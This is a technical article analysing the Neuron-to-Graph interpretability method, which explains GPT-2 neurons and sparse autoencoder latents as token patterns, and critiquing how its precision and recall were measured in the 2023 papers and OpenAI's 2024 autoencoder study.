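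| If several patterns match | the value from the longest | the largest value |

The choice of top-layer tokens matters for neurons that fire more than once in a phrase. For example, a neuron might always reach 0.7 on "only" and 0.9 on the second "if" in "if and only if". The pivot is always "if", so the longer version never stores a pattern for "only" and would miss half of the neuron's firings on this phrase, however many texts it used. The workshop version can store patterns for both tokens, as long as pruning leaves "only" and its context in the text.

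Where a pattern ends matters only near the beginning of a text. If the shortened text is "muddy bank" and "muddy" is unimportant, the longer version stores "bank" with one wildcard before it, so the pattern can't match "bank" as the first token. The workshop version ends the pattern at "bank" and matches it anywhere.

The rule for choosing between several matches can change the prediction more often. In "After all, nobody except Tom knew", two patterns in the trie match:

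| Pattern | Tokens | Stored activation |
|---|---|---|
| nobody except | 2 | 0.81 |
| all [any] [any] except | 4 | 0.70 |

The workshop version returns 0.70, from the longest matching pattern, and the longer version returns 0.81, the largest value. Both count as a firing. In the workshop version, every match predicts that the neuron fires, because every stored activation is above 0.5.

The longer version has no such minimum. Suppose the activation on "except" was 0.80 in the full passage about Tom but 0.45 in the shortened text. This passes the pruning test, so N2G stores the "all" pattern with a value of 0.45. The largest-value rule still returns 0.81 for "After all, nobody except Tom knew", but the longest-match rule would return 0.45 and predict that the neuron does not fire. Storing patterns as the longer paper does but choosing between them as the workshop paper does will therefore miss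 some firings.

Using the longest match makes sense because a longer pattern usually contains more information about the context. If N2G also stored phrases that don't activate the neuron, the longest match could handle exceptions too. A long pattern with a value near zero could override a short one and remove the false alarm about the veterans. But N2G stores only phrases that activate the neuron. Length is also a poor measure of how much information a pattern contains when wildcards count towards it. The four-token pattern above has only one exact context token, "all", the same number as "nobody except".

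### The drawing is looser than the trie

Foote and colleagues call both the trie and a simplified drawing of it a "neuron graph". To make the drawing, they remove the wildcards and end nodes, and merge identical tokens in each layer. Firing tokens are red and context tokens are blue, with brighter colours for higher activation or importance. A bold outline marks a token where a pattern can end.

Foote and colleagues leave the wildcards out of the drawing because, they write, these "do not contain relevant information". That is true of the words that filled those positions, but every prediction depends on the number of wildcards. The small trie requires exactly two tokens between "all" and "except", so it matches neither "all except Tom" nor "all students except Tom". Because the drawing connects "all" directly to "except", a reader might think that the graph covers "all except Tom", or that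 "all" can come anywhere before "except".

Merging tokens creates a different kind of error. The graph in which every pattern includes "out" is an example. Suppose a trie of that shape contains just two patterns, "ran out of" and "fell out with", where the neuron fires on the last word. Both have "out" in the second layer, so the drawing merges the two copies:

```
ran  ──┐       ┌── of
       ├─ out ─┤
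fell ──┘       └── with
```

Someone following the lines will also find "ran out with" and "fell out of", which N2G never stored. With ten words before "out" and two after it, the drawing has 20 routes, but the trie may have only ten patterns. The bold outlines can mislead in the same way. If "out of" were a complete pattern in the trie, the merged "out" would have a bold outline, and "help out with" would seem to match.

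The neuron may well fire on some of the additional combinations, such as "fell out of". N2G changes only one context token at a time, so it leaves many valid combinations out of the trie. People also generalise from what they read. The workshop paper shows a graph from layer 3 that Foote and colleagues say captures the abstract concept of software licensing. A person who recognises the topic can expect the neuron to fire on a licence with different wording, but the trie will match only the token patterns it contains.

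N2G's precision and recall measure the trie's predictions. Nobody has scored the broader hypothesis that a person forms by looking at the drawing. The trie is the only reliable source for claims about exactly what the graph predicts.

### What the format can express

Gao and colleagues describe N2G's explanations as collections of n-grams with wildcards, where an n-gram is a short sequence of tokens. They chose the method because it is cheap to run, and they caution that it is "only able to capture very simple patterns". A formula makes the limits precise. Leaving aside the need for enough preceding text, a graph matches at position $i$ if

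$$\bigvee_{p} \; \bigwedge_{d \in D_p} \left( x_{i-d} = w_{p,d} \right)$$

Here $p$ runs over the stored patterns, $D_p$ is the set of distances at which pattern $p$ requires an exact token, and $w_{p,d}$ is the token it requires at distance $d$. $D_p$ always includes 0, the distance of the firing token. $\bigwedge$ means that all the tokens in a pattern must match, and $\bigvee$ means that one matching pattern is enough.

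Alternatives are therefore easy to express, even when they have nothing in common. One graph in the N2G papers has three separate parts, for variations on the Dutch "de betrokken", the English "a fun, over the top" and the Swedish "kollegers berättigade". The parts are drawn separately only because they don't share a token in the same layer of the graph. Fixed gaps are also easy to express, since each skipped position is one wildcard. This is enough for many neurons in the model's first layer, where a typical graph has a few tokens that the neuron fires on, either after one of a small set of words or in any context.

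Variable gaps are harder, because every distance needs its own pattern. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, give an example from GPT-2 small, a language model from OpenAI. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of the model's attention steps and found a latent that is active on "then" after an earlier "If". Three of the phrases that activate it are:

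| Phrase | Tokens between "If" and "then" |
|---|---|
| If that's his attitude, then | 5 |
| If you want to take the risk, then | 7 |
| If a funeral home is not moving the body, then | 9 |

Friedman and colleagues describe all three with one skip-gram rule, "If … then", which matches at any distance. A trie built from these phrases would have three patterns, with five, seven and nine wildcards, so it would miss a phrase with a gap of six or eight tokens. The sequences in this experiment were 64 tokens long, so the gap can be 0 to 62 tokens, and a complete trie would need 63 patterns for this one rule. Augmentation doesn't solve this, because replacing one token with another leaves the distance unchanged.

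N2G also has to add word classes one word at a time, because each position in a pattern holds either one exact token or a wildcard that matches any token. For example, a neuron might fire on "kg" after any number. A graph that lists only the numbers N2G has found, such as "5", "10" and "70", misses "83 kg", while a graph with a wildcard also predicts a firing on "per kg". Augmentation helps, since a fill-in model given a gap before "kg" is likely to propose more numbers, but it can't complete a large class. Foote and colleagues suggest that a future version could match concepts using embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent tokens.

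The lists grow quickly when a rule has both a class and a variable gap. One of Friedman and colleagues' examples of a rule is "[Canadian city] … speaks", which makes the word "English" more likely. With 20 cities and 63 possible gaps, a trie would need 1,260 patterns to cover it. (Their rules can also describe tokens that must be absent or that have to appear a certain number of times, which N2G's patterns cannot.)

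Repetition is the most extreme case because a trie can't require two positions to hold the same token. To represent even a short rule like "the same token twice in a row", it needs a separate pattern for every token, or 50,000 patterns for a vocabulary of 50,000. For a neuron that fires when any pair of tokens occurs again later in the text, it needs 50,000 squared, or 2.5 billion, patterns for each possible distance between the two occurrences.

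## Measuring precision and recall against the real neuron

In the workshop paper, Foote and colleagues compared the graphs' predictions with the real activations for a sample of neurons, and in the longer paper they did this for every neuron. The graphs did well in the first two layers and much worse in the last two. Both tests used only the texts that activate each neuron most, so precision on ordinary text could be far lower.

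### The 2023 test

For each neuron, Foote and colleagues took the top 20 passages from Neuroscope and split them at random, ten for building the graph and ten for testing it. The test passages contain 10,240 tokens in total. The firing threshold of 0.5 applies to both the real and the predicted activations.

The longer paper describes the scores as "only computed for the tokens on which the neuron fired". Taken literally, this would give every graph that predicts any firing a precision of 1, because false positives can only occur on tokens where the neuron did not fire. The meaning is clearer in the workshop paper, where Foote and colleagues calculate one set of scores for predicting firing and another for predicting non-firing. The non-firing scores are all between 0.99 and 1.0, but a graph that never predicted firing would score about as well.

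These are the average scores for firing:

| Layer | Precision (50 neurons) | Recall (50 neurons) | F1 (50 neurons) | Precision (all 3,072) | Recall (all 3,072) | F1 (all 3,072) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
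| 4 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 |

The workshop sample has the higher F1 in five of the six layers, by up to 0.08. Chance could explain a difference of that size. If the standard deviation of F1 across neurons were 0.3 (an assumed figure), the average of 50 neurons would typically be off by about 0.04. The two papers also use slightly different versions of N2G. The results for all neurons are better to quote because they don't depend on which neurons were sampled.

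### Why the average F1 looks too low

In layer 5, the average F1 for all neurons is 0.37, which is lower than both the average precision and the average recall. This could not happen with a single neuron, because a harmonic mean always lies between the two numbers it combines. In a footnote, Foote and colleagues explain that they calculated F1 for each neuron first and then averaged the results. Two invented neurons show the effect:

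| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Neuron B | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Graph A is much too narrow and graph B is much too broad, but the harmonic mean of the two averages is 0.60, which could be mistaken for the score of a decent graph.

The average F1 is never higher than the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. It is lower exactly when the ratio of precision to recall differs between neurons. For example, if one neuron scores 0.9 on both precision and recall and another scores 0.1 on both, precision, recall and F1 all average 0.5.

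In the results for all neurons, the gap grows from about 0.07 in layer 0 (0.75 against 0.68) to 0.12 in layer 5 (0.49 against 0.37). Some graphs in the later layers are probably too broad while others are too narrow, so changing a threshold for a whole layer would improve some and make others worse.

### What the two lookup tables show

For comparison, Foote and colleagues built two simple predictors for each neuron from the same ten passages. The token lookup records the highest activation seen on each token and predicts that value wherever the token appears. The n-gram lookup does the same for each token and the five before it, so it predicts a recorded value only where all six match.

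Suppose a building passage contains "and we invited nearly everyone except", and the neuron fires on "except". The token lookup will predict that the neuron fires on every "except". The n-gram lookup will miss "and they invited nearly everyone except", because one word is different.

| Layer | Precision (token lookup) | Precision (n-gram lookup) | Recall (token lookup) | Recall (n-gram lookup) | F1 (token lookup) | F1 (n-gram lookup) | F1 (N2G) |
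|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The token lookup's recall is close to an upper limit on N2G's recall, because in the longer version a graph can predict a firing only on a token that was the pivot of a building passage, and the lookup will nearly always have seen that token fire too. N2G's misses can therefore be split by cause. In layer 0, the graphs miss 16% of firings. About 11 percentage points of that are on tokens that never fired in the ten building passages. The remaining 5 points come from patterns that were too strict about context and from tokens that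 fired without being a pivot. In layer 5, the corresponding figures are 19 and 13 points.

N2G loses this recall but gains 17 to 28 points of precision. Some of that gain may not come from context. The token lookup includes every token the neuron fired on, whereas N2G starts from the pivots alone, and a shorter list of tokens produces fewer false alarms. A lookup limited to the pivots would show how much the context adds.

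In layer 0, the n-gram lookup's predictions are nearly always right, but it finds only 13% of the firings. Foote and colleagues take its higher precision as a sign that N2G misses some of the context that matters. That is probably true, since the importance threshold turns some necessary tokens into wildcards. But the comparison is unfair to N2G, because the n-gram lookup makes predictions only on exact repeats, which are the easiest cases, and N2G might be just as precise on those. When the lookup predicts nothing for a neuron, its precision is zero divided by zero, so the average depends on whether such neurons count as 1, count as 0 or are left out.

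N2G has the best F1 in every layer, but it is compared with two extreme baselines, one that uses no context and one that uses a fixed five tokens. Many neurons in layer 0 need at most one preceding word, so a lookup with one context token would be a much harder test there. The token lookup could also be stronger. It stores each token's highest activation, so if the neuron fired on a token once in 50 appearances, the lookup predicts that it will fire every time the token appears. In OpenAI's 2023 study of prose explanations, the lookup table stored each token's average activation instead, according to course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), *Automated Interpretability*.

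### Why the scores fall in later layers

Foote and colleagues explain the decline by saying that neurons in early layers tend to respond to a few specific tokens in narrow contexts, while neurons in later layers often respond to more abstract concepts, which many tokens can express in many contexts. They conclude from the falling recall that ten passages are too few to cover a later neuron's behaviour. They add in the workshop paper that the graphs may over-generalise, which would lower precision.

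The lookup tables help separate the effects of vocabulary and context. The token lookup's recall only falls from 0.89 to 0.81, whereas it should collapse if later neurons mainly responded to more tokens. Its precision drops by more than half, from 0.45 to 0.20, so a token that has fired before is a much weaker sign of a firing in layer 5. The n-gram lookup's precision also falls, from 0.97 to 0.86. About one in seven of its layer 5 predictions is therefore wrong even though the last six tokens match a sequence on which the neuron fired, so something further back must have made the difference. This supports the claim that later neurons need longer contexts, and it doesn't rely on N2G's own pruning.

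More passages would therefore solve only part of the problem, because new patterns can't remove false alarms. N2G's precision falls by 29 points between layers 0 and 5, while its recall falls by 16.

The n-gram lookup's recall doubles over the same layers. Foote and colleagues suggest that a fixed context of five tokens is more than early neurons need but suits later ones better. However, most of the rise comes in a single step, from 0.16 in layer 4 to 0.26 in layer 5. Repeated boilerplate could also contribute to the rise. If a neuron's top passages include several near-copies of a software licence, a random split will usually put copies in both halves, and the lookup will find exact matches. N2G would also benefit from the copies. Removing near-duplicates before splitting the passages would show how much they affect the results.

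Part of the fall in precision may come from how often neurons fire rather than how complex they are. If neurons in later layers fire on fewer tokens per passage, the same rate of false alarms gives a lower precision. Foote and colleagues don't report how often neurons fire in each layer, so readers can't correct for this.

Atkinson and Feucht note that the scores of GPT-4's prose explanations fall with depth, as N2G's do. But in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found that prose explanations of sparse autoencoder latents scored lowest in the first few layers and about the same in all the others. Depth alone doesn't make a unit hard to explain, and N2G's decline may be partly because one neuron can mix several meanings.

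### Nine seconds per neuron

Building the graphs for the whole model took about nine seconds per neuron on one graphics card, excluding the search through 2 billion tokens for the top passages, which Neuroscope had already done. At the same rate, the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL would take 33 days on one card, but the actual time would be longer because a larger model takes longer to run.

N2G's low cost matters even more for testing. Paulo and colleagues estimate the cost of scoring a prose explanation on 100 short contexts. Having the open model Llama 70B judge whether each context activates the latent costs about $588 for 100,000 latents, or 0.6 cents each. Having Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet simulate the activation on every token costs about $31,500, or 32 cents each. But 100 contexts are very unlikely to reveal a false alarm that happens once in 10,000. Testing each latent on a million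 contexts would cost about $59 with the cheaper method and $3,150 with simulation. A graph needs no language model to make its predictions, so the only large expense is running the subject model to get the real activations. For this reason, Gao and colleagues used N2G to measure precision for latents.

### What the top passages leave out

Foote and colleagues acknowledge that their study excludes weaker activations. The test also omits most of the activations that count as firings by their own definition. A neuron that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire about 200,000 times in Neuroscope's 2 billion tokens, but its top 20 passages contain only 20,480 tokens. A passage where the neuron peaks at 0.6 contains a firing, but the test omits it if 20 other passages peak higher.

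In image models, a neuron's weaker activations can be on different kinds of input from its strongest ones. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a neuron that activates most strongly on pictures related to snow and more weakly on dogs. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports that, across 100 randomly chosen units, the kinds of label that best described a unit changed with the range of activations. If a language-model neuron reached 0.9 on software licences and 0.6 on recipes, its top 20 passages might all be licences. A graph could then score perfectly in this test while missing every recipe.

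Paulo and colleagues provide direct evidence from language models too, although they studied prose explanations of latents. They tested explanations of more than 500 latents on 100 activating examples per latent, ten from each tenth of the activation range. Explanations written from top examples alone were more specific and better at rejecting inactive text, but their accuracy fell faster as the activations got weaker. A test that used only top examples would have missed this drop in accuracy.

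The all-or-nothing threshold also discards information, because an activation of 0.49 counts the same as zero. Oikarinen and colleagues compared measures on neurons whose correct explanation they already knew. They checked whether each measure ranked correct explanations above wrong ones. Correlation, which uses the full range of activations, scored 0.88 out of 1, and F1 scored 0.81. The researchers suggest that no single threshold suits every neuron. N2G could easily report a correlation, because each pattern already stores an activation.

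Correlation would not make up for a poor choice of texts, though. In the same study, correlation passed the check for overly broad explanations when the inputs were a random sample, but failed when half of them were top-activating. Oversampling strong activations makes the measure behave more like recall. N2G's test is less skewed than that because each 1,024-token passage contains many tokens on which the neuron doesn't fire, so false positives count. But all of those tokens come from the kind of text that activates the neuron most strongly.

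### The same false alarms on ordinary text

Precision depends on how common firings are. *PhreshPhish* (2025), which presents a dataset for detecting fraudulent websites, gives the relationship as

$$\text{precision} = \frac{R\,r}{R\,r + F(1-r)}$$

where $R$ is recall, $F$ is the share of non-firing tokens that set off a false alarm, and $r$ is the share of all tokens on which the neuron fires. If $R$ and $F$ stay the same, precision falls as firings become rarer.

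Take an invented graph with a recall of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The neuron fires on one token in 100 in its top passages and one in 10,000 in ordinary text. For a million tokens of each, the results would be:

| | Top passages | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Real firings | 10,000 | 100 |
| Correctly predicted | 8,000 | 80 |
| False alarms | 4,950 | 5,000 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.62 | 0.016 |

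On ordinary text, more than 98% of the same graph's predictions that the neuron will fire are wrong. A false-alarm rate of 0.5% is realistic for the top passages. The workshop paper reports recall on non-firing tokens as 0.99 or 1.0, so after rounding, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.5%.

When positives are rare, people can easily overlook the harm done by a small false-alarm rate. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that people misread specificity, the share of negative cases that a classifier correctly labels negative, in this situation. The invented graph has a specificity of 99.5% on both kinds of text. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, can mislead in the same way. For the layer 5 workshop results, it would be about 0.83, although on average fewer than half of the predicted firings are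 real.

The true fall in precision may be much smaller than in the example, because the false-alarm rate is probably lower in ordinary text. A graph can raise a false alarm only on one of its firing tokens, and these are probably more common in the top passages than elsewhere. For example, a software licence will repeat "License" many times, including in places where the neuron stays below 0.5, while most ordinary text doesn't contain the word.

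The frequency of the tokens a graph can fire on limits its number of false alarms. Suppose these tokens make up 0.02% of ordinary text, or 200 in a million. If 80 of them are hits, there can be at most 120 false alarms, so precision is at least 0.40. A graph that fires on a common token such as "of" could produce far more false alarms.

A different effect could lower precision on ordinary text. Suppose a neuron responds to "License" only in software documents, and all of its top passages come from such documents. A graph that ignores the topic will look precise on those passages, but on ordinary text it would also wrongly predict that the neuron fires on "Driver's License". We can't tell from the 2023 results which effect is stronger, so the published precision may not hold outside a neuron's top passages.

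### A sounder test

Measuring precision directly on ordinary text takes little compute. The graph runs without a language model, so an evaluator can run it over tens of millions of tokens of random text and pick a few hundred of its predicted firings at random. The evaluator then runs the subject model on those passages, keeping all the text before each predicted firing. The share of predictions where the real neuron fires estimates the precision, with no correction for how rare firings are. With 400 predictions and a precision near 0.5, the standard error is 0.025.

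Measuring recall requires a sample of real firings, so the model has to process random text, including text where the graph predicts no firing. One pass can record every neuron's firings. A neuron that fires on one token in 10,000 will fire about 100 times in a million tokens, enough to measure a recall of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.04. The 10,240 tokens of a test set like Neuroscope's would contain about one firing if they came from random text.

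For neurons that fire even less often, importance sampling can help. It chooses likely cases more often and then gives them less weight in the result. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used it with image models, where people judged whether each picture contained a concept. Importance sampling needed about one-thirtieth as many judgements as random sampling for the same accuracy.

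The weights matter just as much for a test set with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens. Suppose a graph finds 80 of 100 firings and gives one false alarm on 100 inactive tokens. Its precision is 0.99 in this sample, but the same two rates give a precision of 0.008 for a neuron that fires on one token in 10,000. Even zero false alarms on the 100 inactive tokens would only rule out false-alarm rates above about 3%, so a precision of 0.008 would still be possible.

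A sounder test should also cover the full range of activations. *DECODE* (2026) takes five examples from each of four activation levels for every latent. Delisle and Tan use separate articles for writing and testing explanations, with about 500,000 tokens in each set. They test each latent on up to 50 activating examples from four levels and 50 random inactive ones. For N2G, it would be useful to report how often the graph makes any prediction at each activation level, such as 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.3 to 0.5. A graph that responds when the neuron's activation is 0.4 but not when it is 0.1 performs better than its false alarms suggest.

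Delisle and Tan include as many as 50 harder examples, in which the latent is inactive but a similar latent is active. The equivalent for a neuron graph would be passages that contain a token the neuron fires on, but in the wrong context, such as "except" used as a verb. These passages show what the graph gets wrong, but they are not a random sample, so they should have their own score instead of counting towards precision.

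The test should include both lookup tables, a version limited to pivots, and a version with a single context token. Scoring each neuron with a different neuron's graph is another useful comparison. Huang and colleagues used random pairings like these as a baseline for prose explanations.

Comparisons like these can expose flaws in the test itself. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents. In each test, a language model was given short texts with some tokens marked and judged whether the marked tokens fitted an explanation. The models had a balanced accuracy of 0.84. A rule that only counted the marks, without using the explanation, reached 0.97 when given the number of marks in the inactive examples. Most of the activating texts also had their strongest activation exactly in the middle. N2G's full passages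 don't have that flaw, but anyone who tests graphs on shorter excerpts should cut them at random positions, as Chen recommends.

Each neuron also needs more than one split. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 passages into two sets of ten, and a rare pattern might appear in only one passage. The split hardly affects an average over 3,072 neurons, but it might affect the score of a single graph. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes an experiment with five separate draws of ten texts from a latent's top 100, in which a new explanation is written and scored for each draw. The same procedure would work for N2G, with the test passages kept apart from all the draws.

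The results should include the spread of F1 across neurons, such as the median and quartiles, and the number of neurons that fired too rarely to score. An average F1 of 0.37 in layer 5 could mean that most graphs are mediocre, or that 37% are perfect and the rest have a precision near zero. In the second case, a researcher could keep the good graphs and discard the others.

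## Applying the method to sparse autoencoder latents

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used N2G to test whether simple explanations could predict the activity of their sparse autoencoders' latents with both high precision and high recall. Their autoencoders had up to 16 million latents. OpenAI's scoring method from the year before was poorly suited to this test.

### Why OpenAI didn't use GPT-4

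That method, in which GPT-4 simulates a unit's activations from a prose explanation, can give high scores to explanations that are too broad. One neuron in the 2023 study is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every "stop" still scored highly. According to the list of contributions to OpenAI's study, Leo Gao, later the lead author of the autoencoder paper, discovered this neuron and was the first to notice that the explanations were too broad.

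The score can miss such an error. As a made-up example, suppose "stop" is one token in 10,000 and follows "don't" or "can't" one time in 20. Five of the ten texts used for scoring are top texts that contain the full phrase, so "stop" predicts the right token in them. The other five are random, and if each has 64 tokens, the chance that any of them contains "stop" is about 3%. The explanation will usually look perfect, although 95% of its predictions on ordinary text are wrong.

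Gao and colleagues expect this failure to get worse as autoencoders grow, because the latents become rarer and more specific. For example, a larger autoencoder might have a latent that activates on "don't stop" only in song lyrics. The explanation "stop" would still match all of the latent's top-activating texts, but its precision would be even lower.

Testing explanations on more text would reveal the false alarms, but it would take a lot of computation. The research group EleutherAI reported in a 2024 blog post that simulation used about 24,000 prompt tokens for every five texts. To see 100 uses of "stop", the simulator would have to process a million tokens of ordinary text. Split into texts of 64 tokens, that would take about 75 million prompt tokens for one explanation, or 2.5 trillion for an autoencoder with 32,768 latents. EleutherAI also tried having a language model judge whole texts,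 which used about 3% as many prompt tokens. But this still relied on random inactive texts, which EleutherAI calls "a weak signal for precision".

Gao and colleagues used N2G to avoid this computation. They describe the work as an initial exploration and hope that estimating the precision of plain-English explanations will become practical.

### The autoencoders

The N2G results are for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. The autoencoders take the model's residual stream as input. This is a list of 768 numbers per token that every layer reads from and adds to. Most of the experiments use the residual stream at layer 8.

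An autoencoder of the type described earlier keeps most latents at zero by penalising their total activation during training. Researchers call it a ReLU autoencoder, after the function that sets negative values to zero. Gao and colleagues mainly used a different type, called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero:

$$\mathbf{z} = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b})\big) \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}$$

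Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the residual stream, $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of latent activations, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. Training only has to minimise the reconstruction error, because the function itself limits how many latents are active.

If an autoencoder has $n$ latents and $k$ of them are active on each token, a latent is active on average on $k/n$ of tokens. With 32,768 latents and $k = 32$, that is one token in 1,024.

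### How OpenAI's version builds a pattern

A hypothetical latent is active on "stop" after "don't", "can't" or "won't". In the text "Please don't ever stop singing", its activation on "stop" is 2.0. GPT-2 splits "don't" into "don" and "'t".

N2G first prunes the text as before, to the shortest stretch that keeps half of the activation:

| Shortened text | Activation on "stop" |
|---|---|
| stop | 0 |
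| ever stop | 0 |
| 't ever stop | 1.4 |

It then puts a padding token in each position in turn. If the latent stays active, the position becomes a wildcard.

| Replaced token | Activation on the last token | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 't | 0 | kept |
| ever | 1.5 | wildcard |
| stop | 0 | kept |

The pattern is "'t", then any token, then "stop". Another text might yield the shorter pattern "'t stop", which would match "don't stop", "can't stop" and "won't stop" but not "bus stop". A graph can therefore express the context missing from the prose explanation.

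Gao and colleagues give a cutoff for shortening the text but none for replacing tokens with wildcards. If a latent only has to stay above zero, a token could become a wildcard even when masking it removes 99% of the activation. The patterns would then be broader than those of Foote and colleagues, who keep any token whose masking removes more than three quarters of the activation.

In the last step, which is new, N2G inserts a padding token at the start of the shortened text to check whether the pattern depends on its absolute position. Suppose "stop" alone gives an activation of 1.8, but adding padding in front reduces it to zero. The graph could then require "stop" to be the first token instead of matching it everywhere.

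This check is a useful precaution for GPT-2 small because the residual stream at the first position is more than ten times as large as elsewhere, except in the earliest layers and the last one. Gao and colleagues also found a latent in their autoencoders that usually has a value between 14.6 and 14.8 on the first token and much smaller values later. But EleutherAI found that latents that truly track position make up less than 0.1% of the latents in any layer of GPT-2, so the check is probably more useful for catching errors caused by shortening the text.

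TopK can cause another error, which Gao and colleagues don't discuss. A latent is active only if it ranks among the top $k$. Suppose $k = 32$ and a latent's value before the selection is 2.0 in both the full and the shortened text. If it ranks 30th in the full text and 35th in the shortened one, its activation drops from 2.0 to zero. N2G would then add context that the latent doesn't need. Comparing the values before the selection would reveal the error.

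### Random activations instead of top ones

Gao and colleagues build each graph from a random sample of up to 16 nonzero activations, and measure recall on up to 16 others. This is a bigger change than any of the steps above:

| | Foote and colleagues, longer paper | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Units | MLP neurons | residual-stream latents |
| Texts for building a graph | 10 of the top 20 | up to 16 random activating texts |
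| Text length | 1,024 tokens | 64 tokens |
| What counts as firing | above half the maximum | anything above zero |
| Substitute words | from DistilBERT | none described |
| Test for absolute position | no | yes |

Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 tokens, with 100 activations above half the maximum and 900 below it. A graph that predicts all of the strong activations and none of the weak ones has a recall of 1 under the 2023 definition of firing, but 0.10 under OpenAI's. Scores under the two definitions are therefore not comparable. About 14 of the 16 examples in OpenAI's test will be weak activations that the graph misses, so the test is harder, but it better reflects what the latent usually does.

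Random sampling also changes the graph by adding patterns from weak activations to the trie. For these patterns, the shortened text only has to keep half of an already small activation. The patterns may be accurate, or they may reflect accidental activity.

The small sample limits recall when a latent responds to many different words. Gao and colleagues calculated an "effective number" of tokens for each latent, which equals $m$ if the latent is equally active on $m$ different tokens. About a quarter of the latents formed a group in which this number was always below 100. In the rest, it was sometimes as high as 1,000. If all $m$ tokens are equally common and the graph needs to have seen a token before, 16 examples give an expected recall of at most

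$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^{16}$$

| Number of tokens | Highest expected recall |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 |

A graph can have higher recall if the active token is a wildcard, for example when the latent activates on any word after "Dear". Otherwise, recall may be low only because 16 examples were too few.

The test set is also small. If each of the 16 test examples counts once, a recall of 0.56 has a standard error of about 0.12. That is acceptable for an average over many latents but too imprecise for ranking individual ones. The rarest latents might not supply 16 examples for each set. For a latent that is active on one token in a million, filling both sets would take 32 million tokens of text, on average.

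### How the precision sample was chosen

In the 2025 version of the paper, for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Gao and colleagues write recall and precision as probabilities, with any value above zero counting as active:

$$\text{recall} = P(\text{N2G} > 0 \mid \text{act} > 0) \qquad \text{precision} = P(\text{act} > 0 \mid \text{N2G} > 0)$$

They don't explain in either version how they drew the sample for precision. The definition suggests that they ran each graph over some text, collected the tokens where it predicted activity, and checked whether the latent was active on those tokens. But they don't specify the text or the number of predictions they checked. One of their examples has a precision of 0.97, which requires at least 29 predictions, since 27 correct out of 28 rounds to 0.96.

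If the text was a random sample of ordinary writing, the precision figures are realistic and avoid the main weakness of the 2023 test, but they are too high if Gao and colleagues chose texts partly because the latent was active in them. Comparisons between autoencoders are more reliable than the individual figures, provided the texts were sampled the same way for each.

### Results on GPT-2 small

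Gao and colleagues show one latent that N2G explains well and one that it explains badly:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Words and strings in the test texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.71 | "pranks", "Puns", "Prankster" |
| Badly explained | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | "04Jul65", "2013-11-16", "00260076" |

The first graph is almost always right when it predicts an activation, but it misses 44% of the actual activations. The second latent's texts are full of dates, times and identification numbers, which exact tokens describe poorly because the digits vary. Three of the texts used to test the precision of the second latent's graph contain nearly the same web address, with numbers ending in 100, 101 and 102, so one bad pattern may have caused several of the false alarms.

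N2G generally works best on autoencoders with many latents and few active at once. One likely reason is that each latent then covers a narrower range of text. A small autoencoder might have one latent for negative commands, while a larger one could have separate latents for "don't stop" and "don't worry", each of which N2G could describe with only a pattern or two.

The results also depend on the type of autoencoder. With the same number of latents and similar numbers of them active, TopK's recall was more than 1.5 times ReLU's, and its precision was more than 90% of ReLU's. For example, if a ReLU autoencoder had a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.30, those ratios would give TopK a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.45, and F1 would rise from 0.40 to 0.49.

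Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations. A ReLU latent can be slightly above zero on tokens unrelated to its main pattern. A random test sample will include some of those tokens, and no sensible graph will predict them. If they made up a third of a latent's activations, removing them would multiply recall by 1.5.

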